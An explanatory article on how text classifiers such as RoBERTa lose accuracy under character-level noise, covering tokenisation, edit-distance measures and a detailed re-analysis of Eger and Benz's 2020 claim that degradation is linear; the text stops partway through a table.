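# How the accuracy of text classifiers falls as more of the text is altered

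## Text classifiers, noise and the question of a straight line

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text, or each word in it, one of a fixed set of labels. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, websites use them to find abusive comments, and linguists use them to mark the grammar of large collections of text. The text they receive often contains typing errors, missing letters, joined words and odd symbols, some accidental and some meant to get past a filter. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) surveys the research on this problem and reports that misspellings lower the performance of programs, although people read misspelt text with little effort and sometimes don't notice the errors.

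Researchers measure how much a classifier's accuracy falls by corrupting a set of test texts to a known degree and counting the extra mistakes. Repeating the test at higher levels of corruption gives a degradation curve, a plot of performance against the amount of text altered. The curve might be a straight line, with each equal increase in altered text lowering performance by the same amount, or it might bend. It might depend only on how much text is altered, or also on which characters change and how.

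### Three classification tasks

Part-of-speech tagging labels every word with its grammatical class. In "The car is green", a tagger should mark "car" as a noun and "green" as an adjective. The labels usually come from a standard list such as Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, which has 17 tags, including separate ones for proper nouns, auxiliary verbs and punctuation.

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, from the Stanford NLP Group, is the usual test material. It contains 570,000 sentence pairs that people wrote and labelled by hand. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A sentence about a man inspecting a uniform contradicts "The man is sleeping".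 If the first sentence says two men are smiling and the second says they are laughing at cats on the floor, the pair is neutral. One of the five people who judged that pair chose entailment, so people can disagree about a label even when the text is unaltered.

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes the Jigsaw data for toxic-comment detection, which consist of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Each comment can have several labels or none, and the six possible labels include "threat", "insult" and "identity hate". The average is 0.2 labels per comment, so at least about four in five comments have none.

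The tasks differ in where the decisive information lies. A tagger labels each word separately, so a typo in one word may not affect most of the other labels. In the other two tasks, a single word, such as "sleeping" in the pair about the uniform or a slur in a long comment, can determine the label of the whole text.

### How a typo changes the input

Most current language models work on subword tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Frequent words therefore end up as one token and rare words as several. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a list of values learned in training, and these values are all it receives of the word.

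A typo can change the tokens a model receives. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "doctor", which is a single token for many models. If the last two letters are swapped, the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits the resulting "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while that of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". In both cases, the model no longer receives the token for "doctor" and has to compensate using the fragments and the surrounding words.

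A typo usually changes a word's letters and also splits the word into more tokens, but these are separate disturbances. To distinguish their effects, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) compares misspelt words with correctly spelt ones that the researchers deliberately split into the same number of tokens. A typo can also cause errors without splitting a word into more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Both are ordinary words with their own tokens, yet the change made 6 of 14 models answer wrongly. The models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their tokenisers.

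### Random noise, chosen edits and the label that must survive

A perturbation is any change to the characters or words of an input that doesn't alter the correct label. Character-level perturbations insert, delete, replace or reorder letters inside words. Word-level perturbations replace whole words, usually with synonyms. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) compared the two and found that language models were generally more sensitive to character-level perturbations. This fits how tokenisers work, since a synonym can still be a familiar token even if every letter differs from the word it replaces.

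A different distinction concerns how the experimenter picks the places to alter. Random noise leaves this to chance and takes no account of the classifier. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, used three simple recipes:

- A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters. The program moves through each word from left to right and swaps at each position with a fixed probability, for example 10%, which turns "menu" into "mneu".
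- A flip replaces a letter with a randomly drawn character.
- A scramble shuffles all the letters of a word except the first and the last, so that "used" may become "uesd".

Chosen edits are those that somebody picks because they hurt the classifier most. *Robust Encodings* (2020) counts 431,842,320 possible versions of the sentence "the movie was miserable" if each word may be edited once and must keep its first and last letters. Suppose that one version in a million, or about 430 in total, changes the classifier's answer. A test of a hundred random versions will almost certainly miss all of these, but an exhaustive search would find them, and one is enough.

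Researchers therefore report two quantities. Average-case accuracy is the share of randomly perturbed versions that the program classifies correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts that it classifies correctly under every perturbed version tried. For the imagined sentence, average-case accuracy would be close to 100% and worst-case accuracy would be zero. The degradation curves for random noise and chosen edits can therefore differ considerably at the same amount of altered text.

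Both quantities depend on the correct label staying the same when the text is altered. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robust accuracy as the share of altered inputs on which the program's output equals the correct label of the *altered* input. In practice most experimenters keep the old label, which can easily be wrong for the new text. Substituting one letter turns "he is now asleep" into "he is not asleep", and a classifier that correctly switches from entailment to contradiction is then marked wrong. Numbers are just as easy to corrupt. One of the swaps that Heigold and colleagues show turns a price of $10.74 into $1.074, which no reader could correct with confidence.

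Wang and colleagues cite an examination of existing perturbation techniques in which a significant portion of the altered texts no longer fit their original label, or human judges disagreed about the label. The problem probably grows with the amount of noise, because a heavily damaged sentence is more likely to change its meaning or stop making sense. Part of the fall in accuracy at high noise levels may therefore be unavoidable for any classifier, because the text no longer supports the original label.

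### Accuracy, AUROC and the relative score

Accuracy is the share of labels the program gets right. It works well for tagging and inference but poorly for detecting toxic comments, where a program that called everything harmless would be right most of the time. For that task researchers prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of toxic comments caught against the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged, at each flagging threshold.

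*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a toxic comment with a harmless one. The toxic comment scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

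The chance level is the score a program can get while ignoring the text. For three-way inference it is about 33%, because the three labels are almost equally common in the Stanford data. *Hyperbolic sentence representations for solving Textual Entailment* (2024) lists their shares as 33.39%, 33.27% and 33.34%. For AUROC the chance level is 0.5, however rare the positive examples are (*PredictaBoard*, 2025). Howard (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, explains that a score below 0.5 means the order is inverted, in this case with harmless comments scoring above toxic ones. Normally, though, a degradation curve stops falling once it reaches chance.

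To put tasks with different measures on one scale, Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, divide each score by the score on clean text:

s∗(p) = s(p) / s(0)

Here p is the perturbation rate, the share of words that the experimenter sets out to alter, and s(p) is the score at that rate. A relative score s∗(p) of 1 means no loss. Altıntaş and colleagues instead report the relative drop, 1 − s∗(p).

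Dividing by the clean score sets clean performance at 1 for every task, but the chance level still differs between tasks. Subtracting the chance level c from both scores first gives a fairer measure, (s(p) − c) / (s(0) − c), which is the share of its margin over chance that the classifier has kept. The table shows both calculations for the clean scores and chance levels that Eger and Benz give for their three tasks.

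| Task | Clean score | Chance level | Relative score at chance | Margin over chance left when s∗ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.95% accuracy | about 16% | 0.17 | 52% |
| Natural language inference | 90.41% accuracy | about 33% | 0.37 | 37% |
| Toxic-comment detection | 0.93 AUROC | 0.5 | 0.54 | 13% |

A relative loss of 40% leaves a tagger with about half of its advantage over chance and a toxic-comment detector with almost none. The three relative curves must therefore flatten at different heights. A toxicity curve that levels off near 0.54 has reached chance accuracy, but a tagging curve can fall well below that value.

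### Three shapes and the linear claim

Degradation curves come in three broad shapes. Invented figures for a classifier with an accuracy of 90% on clean text make the difference plain.

| Share of text altered | Straight fall | Steep fall that levels off | Plateau followed by a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10% | 80 | 65 | 89 |
| 20% | 70 | 54 | 86 |
| 30% | 60 | 51 | 72 |
| 40% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

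On the straight line, accuracy falls ten points for every tenth of the text altered. On the steep curve, the first tenth lowers it by 25 points and the last by one, as would happen if light damage were enough to cause most of the errors that noise can cause. The plateau would occur if texts held spare clues, so that the classifier could do without some of them but not all. An experimenter who measured only clean text and text with 40% altered would find the same loss in all three columns, but a developer who expected light noise would want to know which column applied. Because accuracy stops falling at the chance level, a claim of linearity can apply only to a stretch of the curve above that level.

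Eger and Benz tested the language model RoBERTa on text altered in ten character-level ways. They plotted its relative score against edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They reported a "clear (linear) trend" and concluded that an attacker's success depends mainly on altering many characters, despite differences between the kinds of alteration.

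If this held generally, testing would take much less work. A developer could corrupt a test set with any convenient kind of noise, measure the score at two or three amounts, and use a straight line to estimate the loss for other amounts and other kinds of noise. The developer could also estimate accuracy on a given forum from roughly how many characters people mistype there. Searching for the most harmful places to edit would be mostly wasted effort, since an edit to the decisive word of a sentence would lower accuracy about as much as an edit to any other.

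If the linear claim were true, a spelling corrector that undid half of the edits would also win back about half of the lost accuracy, no matter which half it undid. Some defences already measure changes by edit distance. *CERT-ED* (2024) is a method for proving that a classifier's answer stays the same for every version of a text within a set distance, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) shows how hard such proofs are to obtain. On a collection of news articles, one of its classifiers labelled 74.8% of the unaltered texts correctly. The method could prove that the classifier's answer was correct and would stay so after any single-character edit for 38.8% of all the articles, and after any two edits for 13.9%. Such proofs hold whether or not the linear claim is true, because they cover the worst edit as well as the average one. The claim would give a reason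 to measure ordinary noise by the number of edits too. But if the kind or position of an edit matters a great deal, that measure treats a dropped apostrophe as equal to the changed letter that turns "now" into "not".

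## Measuring how much of a text has been altered

Eger and Benz plotted their scores against edit distance, so the straight line they reported depends on how edit distance counts changes. Each insertion, deletion or substitution of a single character adds 1 to the distance, regardless of the character or its position. The measure is also called Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes.

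### Computing the distance

Many different series of edits lead from one string to another, and a program has to find the shortest. It does so by comparing the beginnings of the two strings and working up to the whole. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of string a and the first j characters of string b. If one of the beginnings is empty, the only option is to delete or insert everything in the other:

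D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

In all other cases, D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes the i-th character of a
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts the j-th character of b
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if one has to replace the other

Eger and Benz illustrate their ten kinds of alteration with the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless." In one version, "are" becomes "rae". The table gives D for every pair of prefixes, one from each of these two words.

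| | (empty) | r | a | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| e | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first row and column come from the boundary conditions. Where the row for "a" meets the column for "a", the letters match, so the cell copies the 1 diagonally above and to the left. The bottom right cell gives the distance between the whole words, which is 2. One way to turn one word into the other in two edits is to delete the "a" at the front and insert an "a" after the "r".

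For the word "attacks" in the same sentence, the edit count varies with the kind of alteration. Dividing that count by the word's seven letters gives a normalised edit distance.

| Version | Alteration | Edit distance | Divided by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacs | human typo | 1 | 0.14 |
| attaxks | neighbouring key | 1 | 0.14 |
| ttcks | vowels removed | 2 | 0.29 |
| at:ta:ck:s | symbols inserted | 3 | 0.43 |
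| aacttks | inner letters shuffled | 4 | 0.57 |

The shuffled version has the largest distance even though it contains all seven letters. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a letter, so each move takes a deletion and an insertion. Here both "t"s have to move past "ac".

### Swaps, shifts and whole words

Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbouring letters, a common slip, as one edit instead of two. The name refers to Damerau's 1964 paper *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*, which describes a program that looked up unknown words in a dictionary. The program assumed that each unknown word had at most one error, which could be a wrong, missing or extra letter or a swap. In a test on garbled text, it correctly identified over 95% of such errors.

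On this scale "rae" is one edit from "are". "Aacttks" remains four edits from "attacks", because each "t" would have to change places with both the "a" and the "c". The choice of distance therefore affects the measurement of some kinds of noise and not others. If one swap and one mistyped letter each reduced a classifier's accuracy by the same amount, swaps would seem half as harmful per edit in Levenshtein distance but equally harmful in Damerau-Levenshtein distance.

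Hamming distance is simpler than Levenshtein distance. *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024) defines it as the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. It suits noise that only replaces characters, but moving one character can greatly increase it by shifting the others. *Quasi-metrics, Similarities and Searches* (2008) gives the example of ABCDEF and FABCDE, which differ at all six positions although moving the F takes only two Levenshtein edits.

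Researchers in speech recognition count edits to whole words. They line up a program's transcript with the correct text and calculate the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct text. In an example from *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), the correct text is "please open the windows" and the transcript is "open a window". Two words are substituted and one is deleted, so the word error rate is (2 + 1 + 0)/4, or 3/4. The character error rate uses the same formula but counts characters instead of words, so it equals the edit distance divided by the length of the correct text.

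A perturbation rate set in words is close to a word error rate, as long as every selected word changes and no word boundary moves. Eger and Benz's version of "Adversarial attacks are harmless." with human typos is "Adversarial attacs rae harmless." Two of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate is 50%. Three character edits separate it from the 33-character original, so the character error rate is 9%. Another version, "Adversarial attacksare harmless.", joins two words. The word error rate is again 50%, because one word is wrong and another is missing, but only one of the 33 characters is missing.

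What counts as an error depends partly on convention. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports both an ordinary word error rate and a stricter one that also counts wrong capitals and missing commas. A forum post without capitals or punctuation could have a low error rate on the first measure and a high one on the second.

### What to divide by

Ten edits alter much more of a short message than of a long article. Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022), in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*, illustrate this with two examples in which a pair of strings is four edits apart. One pair is "aabcde" and "abpcg", and the other is two strings of a hundred letters that differ only in the last four. The edit count therefore has to be divided by some measure of length, but each possible divisor distorts the scale differently.

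Dividing the number of edits by the original length gives a value that is easy to interpret, since 0.1 means one edit for every ten characters of clean text. The value can exceed 1 if the noise inserts many characters, just as word error rates can exceed 100%.

Dividing by the longer of the two lengths keeps the value between 0 and 1, but it compresses insertions. "At:ta:ck:s" has ten characters, so its distance from "attacks" falls from 0.43 to 0.30, close to the 0.29 for "ttcks". Inserting k symbols into a text of n characters gives k/(n + k), so adding as many symbols as there were characters gives 0.5, and adding three times as many gives only 0.75. If a classifier's accuracy fell by the same amount with each inserted symbol, it would seem to fall faster and faster on this scale.

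Dividing by the shorter length has the opposite fault of exaggerating deletions. It gives 0.40 for "ttcks", and the value can exceed 1. Eger and Benz divided by the shorter length to judge how alike two words sound when they prepared their phonetic alterations.

Dividing by either length can also break the triangle inequality. A proper distance obeys this rule, which means that going from one string to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. With the longer length as divisor, "ab" is 1/3 from "aba", and "aba" is 1/3 from "ba", but "ab" is 2/2 = 1 from "ba". An experimenter who added noise in two rounds could therefore measure more total damage than the sum of the damage measured in each round.

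Fisman and colleagues prove that the inequality holds if the divisor is the number of edits plus the number of characters kept. Turning "ab" into "ba" by deleting the "a", keeping the "b" and inserting an "a" takes three steps, two of which are edits, so the distance is 2/3. The objection matters little for most noise tests, because typing errors hardly change the length of a text. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015), which documents a program for similarity searches, notes that violations are infrequent when string lengths vary little.

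The method of averaging has a larger effect. Taking the mean of each word's normalised distance gives short words a lot of weight. For "Adversarial attacs rae harmless." this mean is 20%, mostly because of the two edits in the three-letter "are", while the distance for the whole sentence is 9%. The same problem arises with a collection of texts. Suppose a comment of 1,000 characters and a comment of 20 characters each contain ten edits. Dividing all the edits by all the characters gives 2%, while the mean of the two comments' rates is about 25%. When each text has one label, both comments count equally towards accuracy, so the mean over texts matches accuracy better. For tagging, where every word counts once, pooling the edits makes more sense.

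### Turning characters into words

Some experimenters set the amount of noise per character and others per word, and the conversion between the two is not proportional. If each letter changes with probability q, independently of the others, it stays intact with probability 1 − q. A word of L letters stays intact only if all its letters do, so the probability that noise hits the word is:

1 − (1 − q)^L

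At q = 10%, about 47% of six-letter words contain at least one altered letter. The last column of the table below shows how this affects the degradation curve of an imaginary classifier whose accuracy falls linearly with the share of words altered, from 90% on clean text to 50% when every word is altered.

| Letters altered | Three-letter words hit | Six-letter words hit | Twelve-letter words hit | Accuracy (%), six-letter words |
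|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% | 11% | 88 |
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% | 79 |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% | 71 |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 93% | 60 |
| 40% | 78% | 95% | 99.8% | 52 |

When accuracy is plotted against the percentage of letters altered, the straight line becomes a curve that falls steeply and then levels off. Altering the first 10% of letters lowers accuracy by 19 points, while going from 20% to 40% lowers it by about nine, because further changes fall mostly on words that already contain an error.

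Converting from letters to words bends the curve the other way. If accuracy fell from 90% to 50% in a straight line with the share of *letters* altered, a plot against the share of words altered would be nearly flat at first. Damaging half of the six-letter words takes only about 11% of the letters, which would lower accuracy by about four points. Accuracy would fall by the other 36 points as the remaining words were damaged.

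At very low rates the two scales are almost proportional. Altering 1% of letters damages nearly 6% of six-letter words, which is roughly the word length L times the letter rate q. The scales are also proportional if the recipe makes exactly one change in each selected word. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, use such a recipe, selecting between 5% and 30% of the words and mistyping one letter in each. The edit distance then equals the number of damaged words, so a fall in accuracy that is linear on one scale is also linear on the other. A report of a linear fall therefore needs to state both the unit and the recipe.

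### Why the perturbation rate is a poor common scale

The same nominal rate can produce very different amounts of damage. In a text of 100 six-letter words, a rate of 10% means ten altered letters under Zhu and colleagues' recipe. Heigold and colleagues set the rate for each character position, so random flips at 10% alter about 60 letters. Their swaps at the same rate can produce nearly twice the Levenshtein distance of the flips, because a swap of two different letters usually counts as two edits. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) sets the rate per subword token, so the amount of noise depends on the vocabulary of the model being tested.

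Even within one study, the rate may not be comparable across kinds of noise. Eger and Benz aim to alter a share p of the words in each text. When they truncate words, they remove one letter from each selected word, so the number of edits grows in proportion to p. When they insert symbols, they use p first to select the words and then as the probability of adding a symbol in each gap between two letters, so the number of edits grows in proportion to p². The table gives the expected number of edits in 100 words of seven letters, each with six gaps.

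| Rate p | Letters removed by truncation | Symbols inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 384 |

At p = 0.2 the two attacks make nearly the same number of edits, but at p = 0.8 insertion makes almost five times as many. Comparing them at p = 0.8 would make insertion look far more harmful even if every edit did the same damage. Eger and Benz acknowledge that their attacks are not directly comparable at a given p. Plotting the scores against edit distance solves this problem.

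The rate can also overstate how many words change. Some of Eger and Benz's phonetic replacements were identical to the original words, and shuffling inner letters can't change a three-letter word, which has only one inner letter. Their sampling rule adds a smaller shortfall. It goes through the words in random order, alters each with probability p, and stops once it has altered the planned share or run out of words, so a text can have fewer altered words than planned but not more. For a ten-word sentence and p = 0.5, the average is about 4.4 altered words instead of 5.

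Edit distance avoids all of these problems because the experimenter measures it on the finished text.

### What edit distance leaves out

Two texts at the same edit distance from the original can affect a classifier very differently. The distance doesn't determine which edits were made. Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, count ten ways to line up "string" with "align" using the minimum of five edits.

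The position of an edit matters because some words are more important to the answer than others. Zhu and colleagues compared typing errors with spoken fillers, on reasoning tasks rather than ordinary classification. In their example prompt, adding "Um," at the start takes five character edits, including the space and the change of a capital letter, while typing "expkains" for "explains" takes one. On school mathematics problems, the language model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text and 84.0% with fillers added. Mistyping one letter in every tenth word lowered its accuracy to 70.6%. Damaged numbers were the main cause of failure on these problems, because a lost number can seldom be worked out from the rest of the prompt.

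A small edit can also turn one real word into another. In *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery*, Ingels (1996) calls this a real-word error, as opposed to a nonword error such as "aboue" for "above". In one of his examples, a user asks for the price of a Volvo "from the rear 1988". The user meant "year", which is one edit from "rear", but a dictionary check can't detect the error, and a classifier receives a familiar word with the wrong meaning. Nonwords are easier to notice but can be ambiguous, because "aboue" is also one edit from "about".

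A substitution counts as one edit whether or not the new character resembles the old one. Replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape is one edit, as is replacing it with "q". A reader would miss the first change, but a computer treats both new characters as different from the original. Moe and Roald explain that a computer can also store "Å" as either one character or an "A" followed by a separate ring. A program that compares the stored codes directly finds two edits between these forms, even though they look the same. It finds none if it first converts both to a standard form, so measurements of visually disguised text depend on whether the program does this conversion.

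Edit distance also doesn't measure how a tokeniser will divide the altered word. Zhu and colleagues found that how much the noise broke up the original tokens was the best single predictor of whether a correct answer turned wrong. Once they accounted for this, the increase in the number of tokens no longer predicted errors. Their direct comparison, which held the number of tokens equal, was less clear. Llama 3.1 scored 66.2% on prompts padded with neutral words and 64.2% on prompts with keyboard errors, but 68.2% on prompts with swapped letters, which broke up the tokens just as much as the keyboard errors did. The amount of token damage therefore can't fully replace edit distance.

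The number of edits is a poor guide to whether a text keeps its meaning. Removing every vowel from "Adversarial attacks are harmless." takes 11 edits, a third of its characters, but many readers could still understand it. Changing "harmless" to "harmful" takes four edits and reverses the meaning. Deleting "not" and a space also takes four edits, a normalised distance of only 0.01 in a 400-character comment. In speech recognition, *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) applies the word error formula to parts of speech, so replacing one noun with another doesn't count as an error. This isolates grammatical errors, but it would miss a change from "harmless" to "harmful" because both are adjectives.

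Enough noise can destroy a text's meaning. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tests language models at three levels of typing errors and describes the highest as a stress test that goes beyond everyday typing. Errors at the higher levels may destroy information that the task requires, so the researchers asked people to judge whether the altered prompts were still readable and had kept their meaning and key information. Edit distance alone can't show when a text has lost its meaning, because that depends on which characters are lost.

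## The 2020 experiment behind the linear claim

The linear claim comes from a study with a different main purpose. In December 2020, Eger and Benz published Zéroe, intended as a standard test of whether language models can handle damaged text that people can still read. They tried it on RoBERTa, a language model widely used at the time. The linear claim takes up two sentences near the end of their paper and is based on a single plot. An appendix lists the scores for each kind and level of noise, so the claim can be checked more closely.

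### A language model from 2019

RoBERTa is a version of Google's language model BERT that was trained longer and on more text. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained it to predict hidden words. The training program selects about 15% of the tokens in a passage and replaces most of them with a gap marker and a few with random tokens. The model then has to predict the originals. The training text was more than 160 gigabytes of English from Wikipedia, books, news articles and other web pages. Researchers then fine-tune the model, training it further on labelled examples of one task.

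This training gives the model practice in guessing a missing word from its context, but a marker shows where most of the gaps are. A misspelt word has no marker and reaches the model as one or more wrong tokens. Eger and Benz suggest that RoBERTa may have failed their test because many of the alterations in it are rare in large text collections such as Wikipedia.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on clean text and then altered only the test texts, which were about 2,000 sentences for tagging, 10,000 sentence pairs for inference and 234,000 comments for toxicity. Tagging accuracy on clean text is 96.95% in the paper's overview and 96.65% in its appendix. The calculations below use 96.65% because it is in the same table as the scores on noisy text.

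The results describe one model of that period, and some newer models lose much less. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on French text and found average losses of only 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points under its heaviest surface noise. Small models can still be fragile. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters lost 12 points on a version of the Stanford inference data at a typo rate of 20%. Across three datasets, the same noise changed 16.0% of that model's decisions but only 6.0% of the decisions of a model with nine billion parameters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that performance kept falling as the typo rate rose in every type of task it tested. RoBERTa's exact scores are therefore out of date, but the shape of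 the curve for newer models is still an open question.

### Ten ways to alter a word

The ten alterations that Eger and Benz call attacks are all random noise, because the program that makes them picks words by chance and never queries the classifier. The experiment includes no deliberately chosen edits, although its conclusion is about what an attacker needs to do.

The program is set to alter 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in each text (p = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). The table lists the rules it applies to each selected word.

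| Kind of noise | Change to a selected word | Words it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Reorders all letters except the first and last | Under three letters |
| Full shuffle | Reorders all letters | One letter |
| Symbol insertion | Puts a symbol such as ":" into each gap between letters with probability p | Under three letters |
| Vowel removal | Deletes a, e, i, o and u | Up to three letters, or only vowels |
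| Truncation | Deletes the last letter | Under three letters |
| Joined words | Deletes the space before the next word, and sometimes further spaces | None |
| Keyboard typos | Replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, more of them at higher p | None |
| Natural typos | Substitutes a human error from Wikipedia's edit history | None |
| Phonetic | Substitutes a spelling that sounds similar | None |
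| Visual | Replaces each letter with a lookalike with probability p | None |

The phonetic and visual changes needed extra models. For phonetic noise, one neural network turns a word's spelling into sounds and another turns the sounds back into a spelling. The program keeps the new spelling only if a third network classifies it as sounding like the original. For visual noise, a network learned to describe small images of about 65,000 characters, and the program replaces a letter with one of the 20 characters whose descriptions are closest. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) introduced this idea and found that people can reliably recover text altered this way. Eger and Benz intended people to be able to read the altered text in every case except full shuffling, which they included only for completeness.

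The tagging test excluded joined words because a merged word has no single correct tag. That left nine kinds of noise for tagging and ten for each of the other tasks. Testing each kind at three levels produced 87 scores on noisy text.

### The published scores

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for six of the ten kinds. On clean text, RoBERTa scored 90.41% on inference and 96.65% on tagging.

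| Kind of noise | Inference, p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Tagging, p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | 87.40 | 84.75 | 82.80 | 90.62 | 89.09 | 88.95 |
| Truncation | 79.83 | 72.87 | 72.02 | 88.57 | 77.40 | 75.11 |
| Natural typos | 78.43 | 65.60 | 56.31 | 85.34 | 65.36 | 50.06 |
| Inner shuffle | 67.70 | 53.35 | 51.55 | 85.96 | 70.53 | 67.95 |
| Symbol insertion | 75.97 | 52.25 | 34.70 | 81.42 | 46.91 | 18.15 |
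| Visual | 53.07 | 35.26 | 34.37 | 80.52 | 48.14 | 22.44 |

With 10,000 sentence pairs, the choice of test examples could shift an inference score by about one point either way, so most of the differences in the table are much too large to be due to sampling. But the appendix gives only one score for each combination, with no estimate of how much the scores would vary if the researchers retrained the model.

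Phonetic noise did the least harm, but probably because it left many of the selected words unchanged. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) reused the benchmark in *BERT-Defense*, but judged this noise too weak and wrote a new version, which turns "A man is driving a car" into "Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar". The small losses in the first row are therefore weak evidence of how RoBERTa would handle heavily respelt text.

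The rate of decline also depends on the task, so even if every curve were straight, each task would need its own slope. With natural typos at p = 0.8, RoBERTa kept about 41% of its margin over chance in inference and 42% in tagging, but about 93% in toxic-comment detection, where its AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. Eger and Benz suggest that online comments already contain many typing errors, so the model could learn to handle them during fine-tuning. Visual noise, which is less likely to occur in ordinary comments, lowered the AUROC to 0.48, slightly below chance.

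### The plot against edit distance

The plot shows the relative score s∗(p) against edit distance for different kinds of noise. Eger and Benz concluded from its linear trend that the number of altered characters matters most.

The researchers judged the trend to be linear by eye. They report no slope, correlation coefficient or other measure of how well a line fits the points, and they don't compare the line with a curve. They also don't explain, in the main text or the caption, whether they divided the edit distance by the length of each comment or sentence, which matters because online comments can be much longer than the sentences in the inference data.

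The claim is that performance falls in a straight line as more of the text is altered, and that the number of edits matters more than their kind. The published scores allow a rough test of each part.

### The curve for a single kind of noise

Natural typos are the fairest test of the linear claim. Each selected word receives one recorded error, so edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to the share of words altered, and the curve should have the same shape whichever measure is used.

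| Increase in p | Inference: points lost | Per further 10% of words | Tagging: points lost | Per further 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 15.3 | 5.1 |

Tagging accuracy falls nearly in a straight line as more words are altered. Inference accuracy levels off, with the last words altered lowering it about half as much as the first. At p = 0.8, inference accuracy is still 23 points above chance, so it starts to level off well before it reaches chance.

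Eger and Benz describe the decrease under natural typos as linear in every task. The spacing of their levels may have made this description seem more accurate than it is. The step from clean text to p = 0.2 covers 20% of the words, while the other steps cover 30% each. For inference, the losses from level to level are 12.0, 12.8 and 9.3 points. These look fairly even until each is divided by the size of its step, which shows that the decrease slows as more words are altered.

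The sampling rule tends to alter fewer words than planned, and correcting for this may bend the curves further. In a ten-word text, it would alter on average about 15%, 44% and 75% of the words instead of 20%, 50% and 80%. The inference losses for each additional 10% of words altered then become 7.9, 4.5 and 3.0 points, and the tagging losses become 7.5, 7.0 and 4.9, so tagging would level off slightly too. The shortfall is smaller in longer texts, so the correction for the whole test set is probably smaller. The real share of altered words could be lower still if the Wikipedia history contains no errors for some words.

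Truncation also makes one edit in each altered word, but its curve is much less straight. Inference accuracy falls by 10.6 points at p = 0.2, by another 7.0 at p = 0.5, and by only 0.9 more at p = 0.8, ending at 72%, more than twice the chance level. The program skips very short words, so it may run out of words to truncate before it reaches 80%, which could explain some of the flattening. This can't fully explain such plateaus, because vowel removal skips even more words and still lowers inference accuracy from 51.62% to 41.00% between p = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

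The choice of scale changes the result for inserted symbols. The expected number of symbols is proportional to p², so 100 five-letter words, each with four gaps between letters, receive about 16 symbols at p = 0.2, 100 at p = 0.5 and 256 at p = 0.8.

| Increase in inserted symbols per 100 words | Inference: points lost per ten symbols | Tagging: points lost per ten symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
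| 16 to 100 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 100 to 256 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

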